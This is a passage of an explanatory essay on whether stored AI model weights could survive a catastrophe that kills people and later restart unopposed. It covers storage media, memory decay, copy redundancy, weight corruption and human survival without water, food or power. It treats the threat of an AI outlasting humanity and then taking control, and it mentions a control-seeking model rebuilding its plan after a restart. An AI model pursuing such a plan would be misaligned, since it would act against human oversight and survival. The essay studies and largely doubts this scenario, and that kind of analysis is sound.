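# Stored AI model weights and human survival needs: which outlasts a loss of power and supplies

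## The asymmetry and what a power cut erases

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is a computer file made up almost entirely of numbers. A disk that holds it can sit in a cupboard without electricity. A person, by contrast, dies within days without water and within weeks without food, and the pumps, farms and lorries that supply them need power and fuel. A long enough failure of supplies therefore kills people but leaves the disk largely unchanged.

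That contrast raises the worry that AI might be switched off during a catastrophe that kills most or all people, then come back to a world in which nobody is left to oppose it. The catastrophe could be any disruption, meaning an event that stops power or supplies over a wide area for long enough to threaten lives. The argument has five premises, each followed in brackets by the title of the later section that tests it.

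1. A stored model needs no power, and its file stays intact for as long as the disruption lasts ("How long stored weights stay readable without power").
2. People need water and food at short intervals and cannot pause the need ("How long people last without food, water and power").
3. Some disruptions last longer than people can ("Which disruptions stored AI could outlast").
4. Computers able to run the model come through the same disruption in working order ("How long computers stay usable, idle or running").
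5. Someone or something starts the model again ("The steps of restarting a stored model" and "Who would carry out the restart").

It is undisputed that a stored file uses no electricity and that people need water. The problem is the word "people" in the third premise. A month without water would kill anyone who went through it, but the conclusion that no opposition would remain follows only if the shortage reaches everyone. The need for computers and a restart is also easy to overlook, because both are normally available.

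A post published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an advanced AI that deliberately killed all humans would also destroy itself. People run the power stations that supply its electricity and make replacements for parts that break. Each step in making advanced chips depends on a few firms, and much of the know-how exists only in their engineers' heads. The dependence is the same if a disaster kills the people instead. The claim is about current systems, though, and would not hold for a self-sufficient AI, one with robots and industry that could maintain itself without human labour.

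### Weights, working memory and running instances

A language model turns input into output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer uses an enormous number of examples to adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The trained model consists of the weights, a small amount of code and some settings.

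Moonshot AI's information page, *Kimi K3*, gives examples of those settings for a model that the Chinese company released in July 2026. It lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 word-pieces. Without such details and the code that applies them, the parameters are useless. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the weights, so copies exist on machines that Moonshot AI does not control.

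A computer's storage (hard disks, flash drives, magnetic tape) keeps its contents with the power off, while its working memory is far faster but needs continuous power to hold data. To use a model, a computer copies the weights from storage into working memory, usually the memory attached to GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. A copy that is loaded and computing, together with the text and notes it is using, is a running instance. Thousands of instances can run at the same time from copies of one file. When none are running, the model is dormant, meaning it uses no power and can do nothing.

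Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so they do not store its conversations. Moonshot AI gives programmers an example in which a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in the reasoning text before its answer, then gives the first three in the answer. When the user later asks for the other two, the model should produce them, but only because the programmer's software has sent the whole earlier message, including the reasoning, back to the model. The other two numbers are stored in that text, not in the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

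A model can lie dormant because it is separate from any particular machine, and that separation is a design choice. In a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) contrasted digital computers with biology. He wrote that digital computers allow exactly the same model to run on physically different hardware, "which makes the model immortal". He also described an alternative closer to the brain, in which low-power analog machines learn to exploit the quirks of their own components. A model that depended on one device's quirks could not simply move to another, so it would last only about as long as its hardware.

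Hinton also writes in his abstract that this immortality requires a lot of energy and precise fabrication, and a long disruption would take away both. The model is immortal in the sense that a replacement machine could run it, but somebody still has to supply the machine and the power.

### When the power fails

The stored file remains. A sudden cut can damage a file that a computer is in the middle of writing, but running a model only involves reading its weights, so the copy on disk is in little danger from the outage itself. (Slow decay of the disk is a separate matter.)

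Working memory loses its contents almost at once when the power is cut. Most of it is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every cell at intervals on the order of milliseconds. Security researchers have measured how quickly the data decays without refreshing, because a thief might recover encryption keys from a laptop before they disappear. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues filled the memory of PCs built between 1999 and 2007 with a random pattern, stopped the refresh, and counted the wrong bits after various delays. When memory has fully decayed, about half the bits are wrong, the same as random guessing. At normal operating temperatures, full decay took roughly 2.5 seconds on the machine that lost data fastest and an average of 35 seconds on the slowest.

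Cooling memory chips greatly slows the loss of data. At about −50 °C, Halderman and colleagues typically found fewer than 1 per cent of bits wrong after ten minutes without power, and a module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost 0.17 per cent. Such cooling is unlikely in a blackout. Data that survived might still be lost on restart, because the high-end desktops and servers they examined, which support error-correcting memory, cleared it at start-up and offered no way to prevent this. The machines are old and none was an AI server, so the exact times do not carry over to AI servers. Newer memory in the sample tended to lose data faster, which the researchers attributed to denser cells. Whether data lasts two seconds or forty makes little difference in an outage of days or months.

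A power cut at a well-prepared data centre does not have to erase everything in memory. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes tests in which the company cut power, with no preparatory steps, to entire regions, which are groups of data-centre buildings that share power and network connections. Batteries and a signal called the Power Loss Siren let the machines save data from working memory after the supply to a rack fails. The engineers began with new regions not yet in service and worked up to large ones that housed storage and AI workloads.

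Engineers decide beforehand what the machines should save when the power fails. Meta ruled out any data loss in storage and database systems but accepted transient service errors. Losing a half-finished chatbot reply would plausibly count as an acceptable error.

This matters most for AI agents, models that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's plan is largely text. Part of it is in working memory as the conversation or task in progress, and part may be in notes or logs that the surrounding software has written to disk. After a power cut, the notes and logs survive as well as the weights do, but anything that was only in memory is lost.

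Restarting from the weights alone restores the model as it was after training, with no record of its task or of the disaster. Restoring the same agent would also require its notes, the software that fed those notes to the model, and the accounts and network connections through which it acted. After a long disruption, many of those connections would no longer work.

This makes it less plausible that an AI would wait out a catastrophe and then resume a plan against people. Training does put tendencies into the weights as well as knowledge, so if a model tended to seek control before the outage, the restored copy would too, and it might arrive at a similar plan again. But it would be starting over, with whatever information and equipment were available at the restart.

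### The size of the file

How easily a model survives as a file depends partly on how big the file is, and a short formula gives a good estimate:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The formula divides by eight because a byte is eight bits. Developers choose how many bits to use for each parameter. Using fewer bits makes the file smaller but stores each number less precisely. For one trillion parameters at 8 bits each, the size is one trillion × 8 ÷ 8, or one trillion bytes, which is 1 terabyte (TB). The same model takes 2 TB at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

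Published sizes support this. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in his blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 weights come to 1.56 TB. His earlier post *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the sizes of two of Moonshot AI's one-trillion-parameter models, the second of which stores its weights in a 4-bit format.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
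| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 8 (inferred from the size) | 1.0 TB | 1.03 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 0.594 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave another figure for the size of Kimi K2, 958.52 GB. The difference is almost certainly due to units, because some software counts a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes, and 958.52 of those make 1.03 trillion bytes.

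The 4-bit models are 11 to 19 per cent larger than the formula's estimate, partly because compressed formats store some extra data. Kimi K3's format, MXFP4, adds one 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits and the estimate to about 1.49 TB. The remaining 0.07 TB probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot AI left at higher precision.

One ordinary large hard disk could hold several copies of Kimi K3. Copies are cheap to make, and after an open release nobody knows how many exist or where they are. Only an extraordinarily destructive disaster could destroy them all outright. The argument is therefore strong on the narrow question of whether the file would still exist.

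### What "survive" can mean

A model survives in the weakest sense if its file is still readable. This requires an undamaged disk or tape, a working device to read it, and software that can interpret the data layout. *A tape I cannot read* describes a recovery that depended on a single ageing chain of playback and processing equipment, practically the only one of its kind. If such a chain disappears, according to the essay, engineers have to reconstruct the hardware, the signal formats and the calibration before they can read anything.

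Saying that a model can run is a larger claim than saying that its weights survive. Running it takes electricity, suitable chips and enough memory, which can be far more than storage requires. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for Kimi K3, whose file fits on one disk. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one word-piece, since it selects 16 out of 896 groups, called experts, each time. But the selection keeps changing, so the whole file has to be quickly accessible. The 64 is a recommendation for good service, and fewer chips could in principle run the model slowly, but a disk alone can't run it.

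Intact machines also don't resume working as soon as power returns. When Meta prepared to restart a whole region from a fully powered-off state, millions of services had to start and locate one another, and the software that starts all the others had to be running first. Meta's engineers built a separate recovery kit in case that software could not start itself. This was a rehearsal, with staff on hand and the company's other regions still working.

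The strongest sense is that the model can keep running, for years if necessary. This requires repair, replacement parts, fuel and labour. A server restarted with a diesel generator stops when the diesel runs out. The objection from AI Impacts applies most strongly here, because a chip that works on the day of the restart will still wear out, and today people make the replacements.

A disruption can kill almost everyone in the area it covers without ending the human species, provided enough people elsewhere can feed themselves and raise children. The species can continue even if the survivors have no computers or electricity.

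The fair comparison depends on which of these meanings applies. A running instance and a living person both depend on continuous supply, but the person lasts far longer, surviving for days without water while the instance stops within seconds of losing power. AI looks durable when a dormant file, which can do nothing, is compared with a living person, who can still act. For AI to return to a world without human opposition, the file must survive, the disruption must leave nobody able to interfere, and the model must start and keep running without the people who now supply its power and parts. Any survivors able to restart the model could also refuse to, or switch it off again.

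## How long stored weights stay readable without power

The argument's first premise is that a model's file stays intact for as long as a disruption lasts. Every storage medium decays, so the premise can hold only for disruptions up to a certain length, which depends on the medium. Data retention, the time a medium stays readable without power or maintenance, ranges from a few months for a worn-out flash drive in a hot room to half a century for at least one magnetic tape. Glass may last for thousands of years, but that figure is extrapolated from heating experiments.

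A developer probably keeps copies of the weights on more than one medium. Servers that run models usually load the weights from flash because it is fast, while hard disks and tape are cheaper for copies that nobody expects to need soon.

### Flash drives

A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash memory, as electric charge in microscopic cells. Insulation around each cell holds the charge in place when the power is off, so flash keeps data much longer than working memory does. But the insulation is imperfect, and electrons slowly escape. Once enough have escaped, the drive reads the wrong value.

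Heat makes electrons leak from the cell faster because a semiconductor conducts better when it is warmer, as Vättö (2015) explains in *The Truth About SSD Data Retention*. Wear has a similar effect, because writing and erasing a cell stresses the thin layer of oxide that holds the electrons in. A smaller leak is enough to change the stored value when a cell holds more bits, because the cell has to distinguish more levels of charge, with four levels for two bits and eight for three.

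JESD218, a standard from the memory-chip standards body JEDEC, sets the minimum time that solid-state drives must keep data without power. *JEDEC SSD Endurance Workloads* (Cox, 2011), by the chairman of the committee responsible for the standard, lists the requirements. A client drive, the type in a laptop, must keep its data for one year at 30 °C, and an enterprise drive, the type in a server, must keep it for three months at 40 °C. The *NVMe SAS SATA Endurance White Paper*, from the data storage trade association SNIA, gives the same figures for a later revision of the standard.

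The retention figures, including the three months for data-centre drives, describe drives at the end of their rated wear. Manufacturers state how many terabytes an owner may write to a drive, and the drive must still meet the retention requirement after the owner has written that much. Several news sites missed this in 2015 and reported that unpowered SSDs lose data within days. SNIA's *SSD Data Retention Issue Debunked* traces the story to a misreading of one of Cox's slides. The shortest figure in the underlying table was about one week, for a drive that ran cool (25 to 30 °C) and then sat without power at 55 °C. Vättö says new drives typically retain data for more than ten years. He was writing about drives that store two bits per cell, so ten years may be too high for the many current drives that store three or four.

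A drive that holds weights is probably closer to new than to worn out, because most wear comes from writing, and the file is written once and then read many times. The exception would be a drive that a server also uses for logs or partial training results, which it constantly overwrites.

A YouTuber called HTWingNut compared the two conditions in a small test, leaving cheap 128 GB drives, each rated for 60 TB of writing, on a shelf for two years. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues* reports that the drive he had barely used returned every file intact, although its error correction had activated hundreds of times. On the worn drive, to which he had written 280 TB, four files were corrupt, and checking the contents took 43 minutes instead of 10. Neither type had shown any problem after one year. Two drives can't establish a failure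 rate, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges, but the result is what one would expect from the standard.

Long-term retention is hard to predict from the first few weeks of measurements. Most modern flash is 3D flash, in which manufacturers stack the cells in layers. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) found that these chips lose charge quickly within seconds of writing and that the loss later slows, so a straight line through the early measurements would predict failure too soon. The same experiments found that 3D flash was more susceptible to this early loss than the older flat design.

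According to *Data Retention in Solid-State Drives*, a technical note from the SSD maker Solidigm, flash keeps data indefinitely if something rewrites it before the retention period runs out. Rewriting stops when the power fails, so the data then lasts only as long as the retention period. The building also loses its cooling, but the machines stop producing heat, so unpowered drives would drift towards the temperature outside. A cool climate would therefore help preserve the data.

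### Hard drives

A hard drive stores bits as tiny magnetised regions on a spinning platter. The magnetisation fades very slowly, so an idle drive is more likely to fail because a part breaks down than because the data fades. The heads that read the platter can stick to it, the bearings can seize and the contacts can corrode. The data may still be almost fully intact when the drive no longer spins.

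The best evidence on old drives comes from the music industry. Iron Mountain, a storage company, keeps large numbers of drives for record labels and other clients. *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024), an article in the sound engineering trade magazine Mix, reports that around one-fifth of the 1990s drives that clients ask the company to work on are unreadable. Those drives were about 25 to 34 years old. They are not a random sample, since clients usually ask for a drive only when they want to reissue what is on it, but there is no obvious reason this would make the failure rate look much worse than it is.

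About four-fifths of the drives were still readable after roughly three decades, far longer than any power cut in the argument needs to last. Iron Mountain's staff can read almost any old format if the platters still spin and are undamaged. A survivor with one ordinary computer would do worse. Mix mentions obsolete connectors and even a missing power adapter as obstacles to reading old drives. Today's largest drives may also age differently because they are filled with helium, which can leak.

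### Magnetic tape

Tape avoids some of these mechanical problems because the cartridge or reel has few moving parts. The motors, heads and electronics are in a separate drive that an owner can repair or replace. The tape itself is a plastic strip coated with magnetic particles in a binder, a kind of glue. Over time some binders absorb moisture and turn sticky, and the coating comes off on the drive.

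A tape that Bell Laboratories produced in June 1974 was still readable 51 years later. It holds the Fourth Edition of Unix, an early version of the operating system. *An initial analysis of the discovered Unix V4 tape* (Spinellis, 2025) dates that edition's release to November 1973. A group at the University of Utah found the tape in July 2025, and Al Kossow, a software curator, read it at the Computer History Museum on 19 December 2025. The tape's production date comes from SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot* (2026), an interview with Thalia Archibald, a Utah doctoral student who took part in the recovery.

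The university had long since lost the equipment to read such tapes. Kossow used a modified drive that recorded the raw electrical signal from the tape before the drive's circuits converted it to bits. Separate software then extracted 2.4 mebibytes of data from 1.1 gibibytes of signal. Working from the raw signal lets the software recover data that an ordinary drive would reject.

Only two of nearly 5,000 blocks were bad in that first reading, according to the description in Bitsavers, an online archive of old software. *unix v4 tape found* (Archibald, 2025) describes how a volunteer, Yufeng Gao, repaired them. He first worked out the missing characters from the readable text. Then he used the check values that the original machine had recorded with each block, and found a mistake in one of those values too. His version matched the one Kossow had produced. Within hours of Archibald posting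 the data, somebody started the system on a simulated computer.

The tape was a good one to start with. Before the recovery attempt, Kossow wrote in *unix v4 tape found* (2025) that a 3M tape from the 1970s had "a pretty good chance" of being recoverable, and implied much worse odds for Memorex tape from the early 1980s. Archibald adds that the tape had not been used much. Successful recoveries also get more publicity than failures, so one tape is weak evidence about the average.

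The weights of Kimi K3 are also more than 600,000 times larger than the contents of the Unix tape. Gao could repair a block of program text by eye because a person can see which letter is missing from a word, but nobody can tell by looking whether one weight among trillions is correct. Repairing a damaged model would therefore depend much more on check values and spare copies.

Manufacturers typically say that modern tape cartridges keep data for up to 30 years in controlled storage. A working drive that can read the tape may become hard to find before the tape decays, because current drives read only cartridges of their own generation or the one before.

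### Film and glass

Photographic film can store data as a pattern of light and dark dots, which a camera can read. In 2020 the code-hosting company GitHub and its partner Piql wrote 21 TB of public software to 186 reels and put them in a former coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic. That is about 113 GB a reel, so Kimi K3's weights would take 14 reels. Some pictures on ordinary film from the 1890s are still viewable, but the claims that data film will last 500 or 1,000 years are extrapolations.

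Microsoft's Project Silica has used lasers to write data inside glass. Very short pulses change how a tiny region of the glass bends light, and a microscope reads the changes layer by layer. Dumé (2026) reports in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* that a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick can hold 4.8 TB. Three copies of Kimi K3 would just fit. Writing one copy at the best reported speed, 25.6 million bits a second, would take five to six days.

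The team says that the glass could keep data for more than 10,000 years. To reach that figure, the researchers heated written plates repeatedly to 500 °C, measured how the marks changed, and calculated how slowly the same change would happen at lower temperatures. Such calculations generally use the Arrhenius equation:

rate of decay = A × e^(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is a physical constant, and A and E are numbers that researchers fit to their measurements. Because T is in the exponent, a modest drop in temperature slows decay greatly. According to Dumé, the equation gives a lifetime of 10,000 years at 290 °C, and it would give a far longer one at room temperature. This extrapolation is valid only if the process that erases the marks at 500 °C is also the main cause of decay at lower temperatures.

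The test also covers only heat. Richard Black, who leads the team, acknowledges that the figure leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, both of which a glass plate in a collapsed building would face. The experiments support the claim that warmth alone won't erase the data, but they don't show that a plate would survive 10,000 years of weather, earthquakes and human activity.

Reading the glass takes special equipment too. In the newer version of the technique, neighbouring marks blur into one another, and Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes using a machine-learning model to tell them apart. Anyone who stored an AI model this way would also need to keep that smaller model somewhere easier to read. Microsoft has demonstrated the glass with a film and music, and says the research phase is complete. It has not announced a product,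 so for now a model's survival depends mostly on flash, hard disks and tape.

### Why copies matter more than media

A developer could look for a medium that lasts longer, but making more copies usually helps more. Suppose that each copy has the same chance of disappearing in any year, whatever happens to the others, and write λ for the rate of loss. One copy survives t years with probability e^(−λt), so it is lost with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The chance of losing all n copies is that number multiplied by itself n times, which gives:

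chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − (1 − e^(−λt))^n

If λ is 0.1 a year, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, roughly one copy in ten disappears each year. A single copy then has a 5 per cent chance of surviving 30 years. The chance that at least one copy survives that long is about 40 per cent with 10 copies and about 99.4 per cent with 100.

A single copy on a medium ten times as reliable (λ = 0.01) would have a 74 per cent chance of staying readable over the same period. The owner could do about as well with 27 copies on the poor medium. Making that many copies of a file that anyone may download is much easier than inventing a better disk.

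Iron Mountain's drives suggest that an annual loss rate (λ) of 0.1 is too high for hard disks in good storage. If one-fifth fail over about 30 years, λ is roughly 0.007, and three independent copies would give a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one survives. But people also delete models they no longer use and throw away old computers, so 0.1 could even be too low for a copy on an ordinary user's machine.

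The constant rate is also a simplification, because old media tend to fail faster than new ones. People normally copy important files to new drives before the old ones fail, but during a long disruption nobody may do that. The relevant age of each copy is therefore the time since it was last written, including any years before the disruption.

The more serious problem is that copies may not fail independently. Robert Koszela of Iron Mountain told Mix about a hard drive still in its new case, next to a second case holding the safety copy. Both drives were dead. If each drive had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, both would fail in one pair out of 25. Two drives of the same make and age, kept on the same shelf, are likely to fail together more often than that. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, and a mistaken command can delete every copy that one company controls. Losing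 an encryption key makes every copy that depends on it useless.

A simple way to include such events is to assume a probability q that something destroys every copy. The formula's result is then multiplied by 1 − q, so the chance that at least one copy survives can't exceed 1 − q, however many copies there are. If q is 10 per cent, the chance of losing the model is at least 10 per cent, even with a million copies.

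Splitting a copy across drives also lowers its chance of surviving. A model may be too large for one drive, or a data centre may spread it over several for speed. If a copy needs two drives and has no redundant data, both drives must survive, so the copy's chance of lasting 30 years falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. This table shows the chances of survival over 30 years for λ = 0.1.

| Number of copies | One drive per copy | One drive per copy, with a 10% chance of a shared loss | Two drives per copy, halves not interchangeable | Two drives per copy, halves interchangeable |
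|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 89.5% | 22% | 98.8% |

The last column assumes that someone can combine the first half of one copy with the second half of another. That requires every owner to have split the file in the same place, and someone to collect the surviving drives. Developers normally publish large models as numbered files, so people who download the same release have matching parts. Collecting the drives would be harder after a disaster that stopped transport and communications.

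Data centres can also add redundancy within a copy by storing extra data, calculated from the rest, that software can use to rebuild the contents of a failed drive. This helps against scattered drive failures, but not against a fire that destroys the whole building.

### How much damage a model tolerates

A stored copy can be slightly damaged without being lost. Whether a damaged model still works depends heavily on which bits have changed.

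Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two that sets the size of the number), and seven give the finer digits. If a weight is about 0.02, flipping its lowest bit changes it by less than 1 per cent, which would be very unlikely to affect the output noticeably. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies the weight by 2^128, to about 7 × 10^36. That is far larger than every other term in the calculation, so the model would probably produce nonsense.

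Compressed formats limit the damage from most errors. In MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3, a 4-bit weight can only range from −6 to 6 before scaling, so flipping one of its bits cannot create an enormous number. But each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, and flipping the highest bit of that scale can make all 32 weights enormous. Only one of the 136 bits in each group is the highest scale bit, so a single random error has a less than 1 per cent chance of hitting one, but 100 random errors have about an even chance of hitting at least one.

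Kimi K3's division into experts gives some further protection, because an error in one expert has no effect until the model selects that expert. If the model selected all experts equally often, it would use any given one about once every 56 word-pieces, so even a short answer would probably use the damaged expert. Software could find and reset the worst errors before then, because a scale of 10^36 is easy to detect among neighbours of ordinary size.

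Experiments on language models confirm that a few parameters matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) showed that setting a single parameter to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text. In *AttentionBreaker* (Das et al., 2024), researchers searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for its most harmful bits, and flipping three of them cut its score on a standard test of knowledge from 67 per cent to zero. Both groups chose their targets deliberately, whereas decay strikes at random, so these results show the effect of damage to the worst few bits rather than the typical effect of an ageing disk.

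Random errors should also be rare in a drive that meets its specification. Cox's slides give the limit for a client drive as one unrecoverable error per 10^15 bits read. The Kimi K3 file contains about 1.25 × 10^13 bits, so a drive exactly at the limit would produce one such error in about 80 complete reads. The limit for enterprise drives is ten times stricter. But Cox treats this error rate as a short-term measure, and a drive left without power past its retention period could produce far more errors.

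When a drive finds an error it can't correct, it usually reports a small block of data, often 4,096 bytes, as unreadable. In Kimi K3, that block would hold about 7,700 of the 2.8 trillion weights. Replacing it with zeros would probably do little harm unless it contained one of the rare critical weights. Damage to the files that hold the settings, or to the index that lists where each part of the model begins, could stop the model from loading. Those files take up so little space that an owner could keep hundreds of copies.

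The owner can use checksums to find which parts are damaged. A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost always changes the checksum. HTWingNut found his four corrupt files this way. Checksums only detect errors, but an error-correcting code stores enough extra information to restore the original bits, as long as not too many are damaged.

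If each file in a model has a checksum, someone can assemble a good copy from several damaged ones. Suppose a model comes as 100 files, and each file in every copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of having been ruined by decay. A single copy would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of being complete. With three copies, a file is lost only if it is bad in all three, so the chance of recovering the whole model is almost 99 per cent. This requires a list of the correct checksums, or at least two copies that agree.

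### Who keeps old weights

The people who hold a model's weights decide whether copies exist. Developers regularly withdraw old models from public use. But in November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

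Anthropic's reasons reflect the difference in cost between storing a model and running it. Haggstrom quotes the company's explanation in *On model weight preservation* that the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in line with the number of models. Keeping only the files is cheap by comparison, and Anthropic describes preservation as a small, low-cost first step. It has already applied the policy to Claude Opus 3, which went out of service on 5 January 2026 and was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Model deprecations*, the company says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

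The commitment makes it much less likely that Anthropic will delete old weights to save money. It protects less well against a catastrophe, since a disaster that killed the company's staff or ended its business would leave the drives with nobody obliged to look after them. Copies under one company's control can also be lost together, for example through a shared deletion system or shared encryption keys.

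Open-weight models don't depend on one company in this way. People download them for their own reasons and store them on different drives, possibly on different continents. A single cause is therefore much less likely to destroy every copy, even though any one copy may be on a cheap SSD or due for deletion next month. The most capable open-weight models may be the least widely copied, because a 1.56 TB file fills most of a typical home computer's storage. A model a hundredth of that size fits on a memory stick, and a machine that could run it would be far easier to find after a disaster.

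## How long people last without food, water and power

A person with nothing to drink usually dies within about a week, and a person with water but no food within two or three months. In most disasters, though, people still get some water or food, so the number of deaths in a city or country depends on how much reaches them.

### Days without water

A resting adult in mild weather loses at least 1.5 litres of water a day. Tipton and Montgomery (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, attribute about half a litre each to the skin, breath and urine. The body produces up to half a litre of water a day by breaking down food or fat, so a resting adult needs to drink at least about 1 litre a day. Someone walking about in the heat may need 4 litres or more.

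Death usually follows the loss of 15 to 20 per cent of the body's water, which allows a rough estimate:

days of survival = fatal loss ÷ net loss per day

A 70 kg adult contains about 42 litres of water, so the fatal loss is between 6 and 8 litres. A person losing a net 1 litre a day would reach that in six to eight days, and one losing 2.5 litres a day in hot weather would reach it in about three. Both estimates agree with the medical literature. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, gives about one week for strikers who refuse both food and drink, and Tipton and Montgomery give as little as three days in a hot climate.

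By the same estimate, someone who drinks half a litre of water a day halves their net water loss and lasts roughly twice as long.

### Weeks without food

The body carries a much larger reserve of energy than of water. Without food, it uses up its stored carbohydrate in the first few days, then lives mainly on fat for weeks, and finally breaks down so much muscle that organs fail. According to Tipton and Montgomery, people who eat nothing usually die within 40 to 60 days, most often from infection, organ failure or cardiac arrest.

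Body fat supplies roughly 7,700 kilocalories (kcal) per kilogram, and a resting adult uses about 1,400 kcal a day, so ten kilograms of spare fat would last about 55 days. Heavier people can last far longer. *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* describes the record holder, a Scottish man named Angus Barbieri, who weighed 207 kg when he stopped eating in June 1965. He fasted for 382 days, with vitamins, potassium and unlimited calorie-free drinks, and lost 125 kg. At 7,700 kcal per kilogram, that is about 2,500 kcal a day, close to what an ordinary active adult uses.

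Researchers cannot ethically starve volunteers to death, so much of the evidence on how long people of normal weight survive without food comes from hunger strikes. *Intermittent Fasting* records three Irish cases. Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, died in 1920 after 74 days, and Joseph Murphy died on the same day after 76. Bobby Sands died in the Maze prison near Belfast in 1981 after 66 days. Newspapers quoted medical experts who thought a fast as long as MacSwiney's was impossible, and many people suspected that someone was secretly feeding him. In *Death from Starvation*, Macfie (1920) replied that the length was not surprising, since a professional faster called Succi had already survived 45 days without food.

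These men lasted longer than Tipton and Montgomery's 40 to 60 days, and the German study also gives an average of two to three months for strikers who drink. Hunger strikers probably last longer because they have clean water, a bed and often a doctor. A person starving after a disaster may have to walk for water, keep warm and fight off infections, all of which shorten survival.

How long hungry people can still act matters for the argument about AI. Fit people seem to keep their normal capacity for work for up to ten days on very little food. Their endurance suffers once they have lost about a tenth of their weight, and then falls by about 4 per cent for each further 1 per cent lost. Tipton and Montgomery also report that starving people became apathetic and confused, but could still act purposefully when there was a chance of getting food. For several weeks, then, survivors could still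 repair a pump or switch off a machine.

### The daily minimum

The Sphere Handbook gives aid agencies planning figures for the water and food that whole populations need. Each person needs 2.5 to 3 litres of water a day for drinking and in food, 2 to 6 litres for hygiene and 3 to 6 litres for basic cooking. The standard minimum is 15 litres a day, although 7.5 may be acceptable for a short time in a severe drought. The planning figure for food energy is 2,100 kcal a day, or about 100 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one large AI server draws.

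Water is much harder to replace than food in those quantities. Supplying 2,100 kcal a day to each person in a city of one million would take about 620 tonnes of grain, which 25 large lorries could carry. Delivering just enough water for survival would take 100 to 120 lorries a day, and delivering the full 15 litres per person would take 600. A city can therefore live on delivered food for a while, but it almost always needs its own water supply.

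### What happens when the electricity stops

Electric pumps draw water from rivers and wells, push it through treatment works and lift it into reservoirs. If a reservoir is on high ground, gravity keeps the taps running until it empties, often within a day or two. People on the upper floors of tall buildings lose water sooner because those buildings need their own pumps. Most cities also pump their sewage, which backs up into homes or overflows into rivers when the pumps stop. People may be trying to drink from those same rivers.

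Many waterworks and hospitals have diesel generators, but these usually hold fuel for only a few days. Lorries can bring more only if depots and filling stations have electricity to pump fuel out of their tanks. Fuel delivery is therefore the weak point in a long outage, because several services depend on diesel once the grid fails.

The times in this table are approximate and vary with the weather and with how much backup a place has.

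| Time without power | What typically fails | Who is in danger first |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Home medical devices, lifts, pumps in tall buildings | People on ventilators or oxygen machines |
| One to three days | Refrigerators, dialysis clinics, some water supplies | Kidney patients, people whose medicine must stay cold |
| Three days to two weeks | Generators without new fuel, water treatment, sewage pumps, shop deliveries | Babies, frail old people, anyone without clean water |
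| Weeks to months | Food distribution, routine health care, disease control | Most people, starting with the poor and the sick |

Dirty water would probably kill more city dwellers than thirst. Most cities have a river, lake or canal, and people will drink from it before they die of dehydration. Sphere advises agencies to put quantity ahead of quality if they can't provide both, because even water of moderate quality prevents dehydration. But untreated water spreads diarrhoea, which makes the body lose more water.

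*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that electricity, transport, health care and logistics depend on one another, but that this alone doesn't prove a local failure will spread. Spare equipment, other suppliers, skilled staff and emergency services can all contain it.

Real outages give some idea of the death rate when help does arrive. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) mentions an island where less than 20 per cent of the electricity was back after a month and every community had power and water outages. Puerto Rico had months of such conditions after Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Harvard-led researchers later surveyed 3,299 households, compared the death rate since the storm with the previous year's, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December.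 The sample contained few deaths, so the range of uncertainty was wide, from about 800 to about 8,500. The surveyed households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water.

A later study by George Washington University used death records instead, adjusted for the many people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, which the government adopted as the official toll. That is about one death for every 1,100 inhabitants, including deaths from the storm itself. In the household survey, interrupted medical care was a major cause of death. Ships and aircraft could supply Puerto Rico from a functioning mainland, so its death rate is weak evidence of how many people would die in an outage that reaches everywhere.

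### How much food is in store

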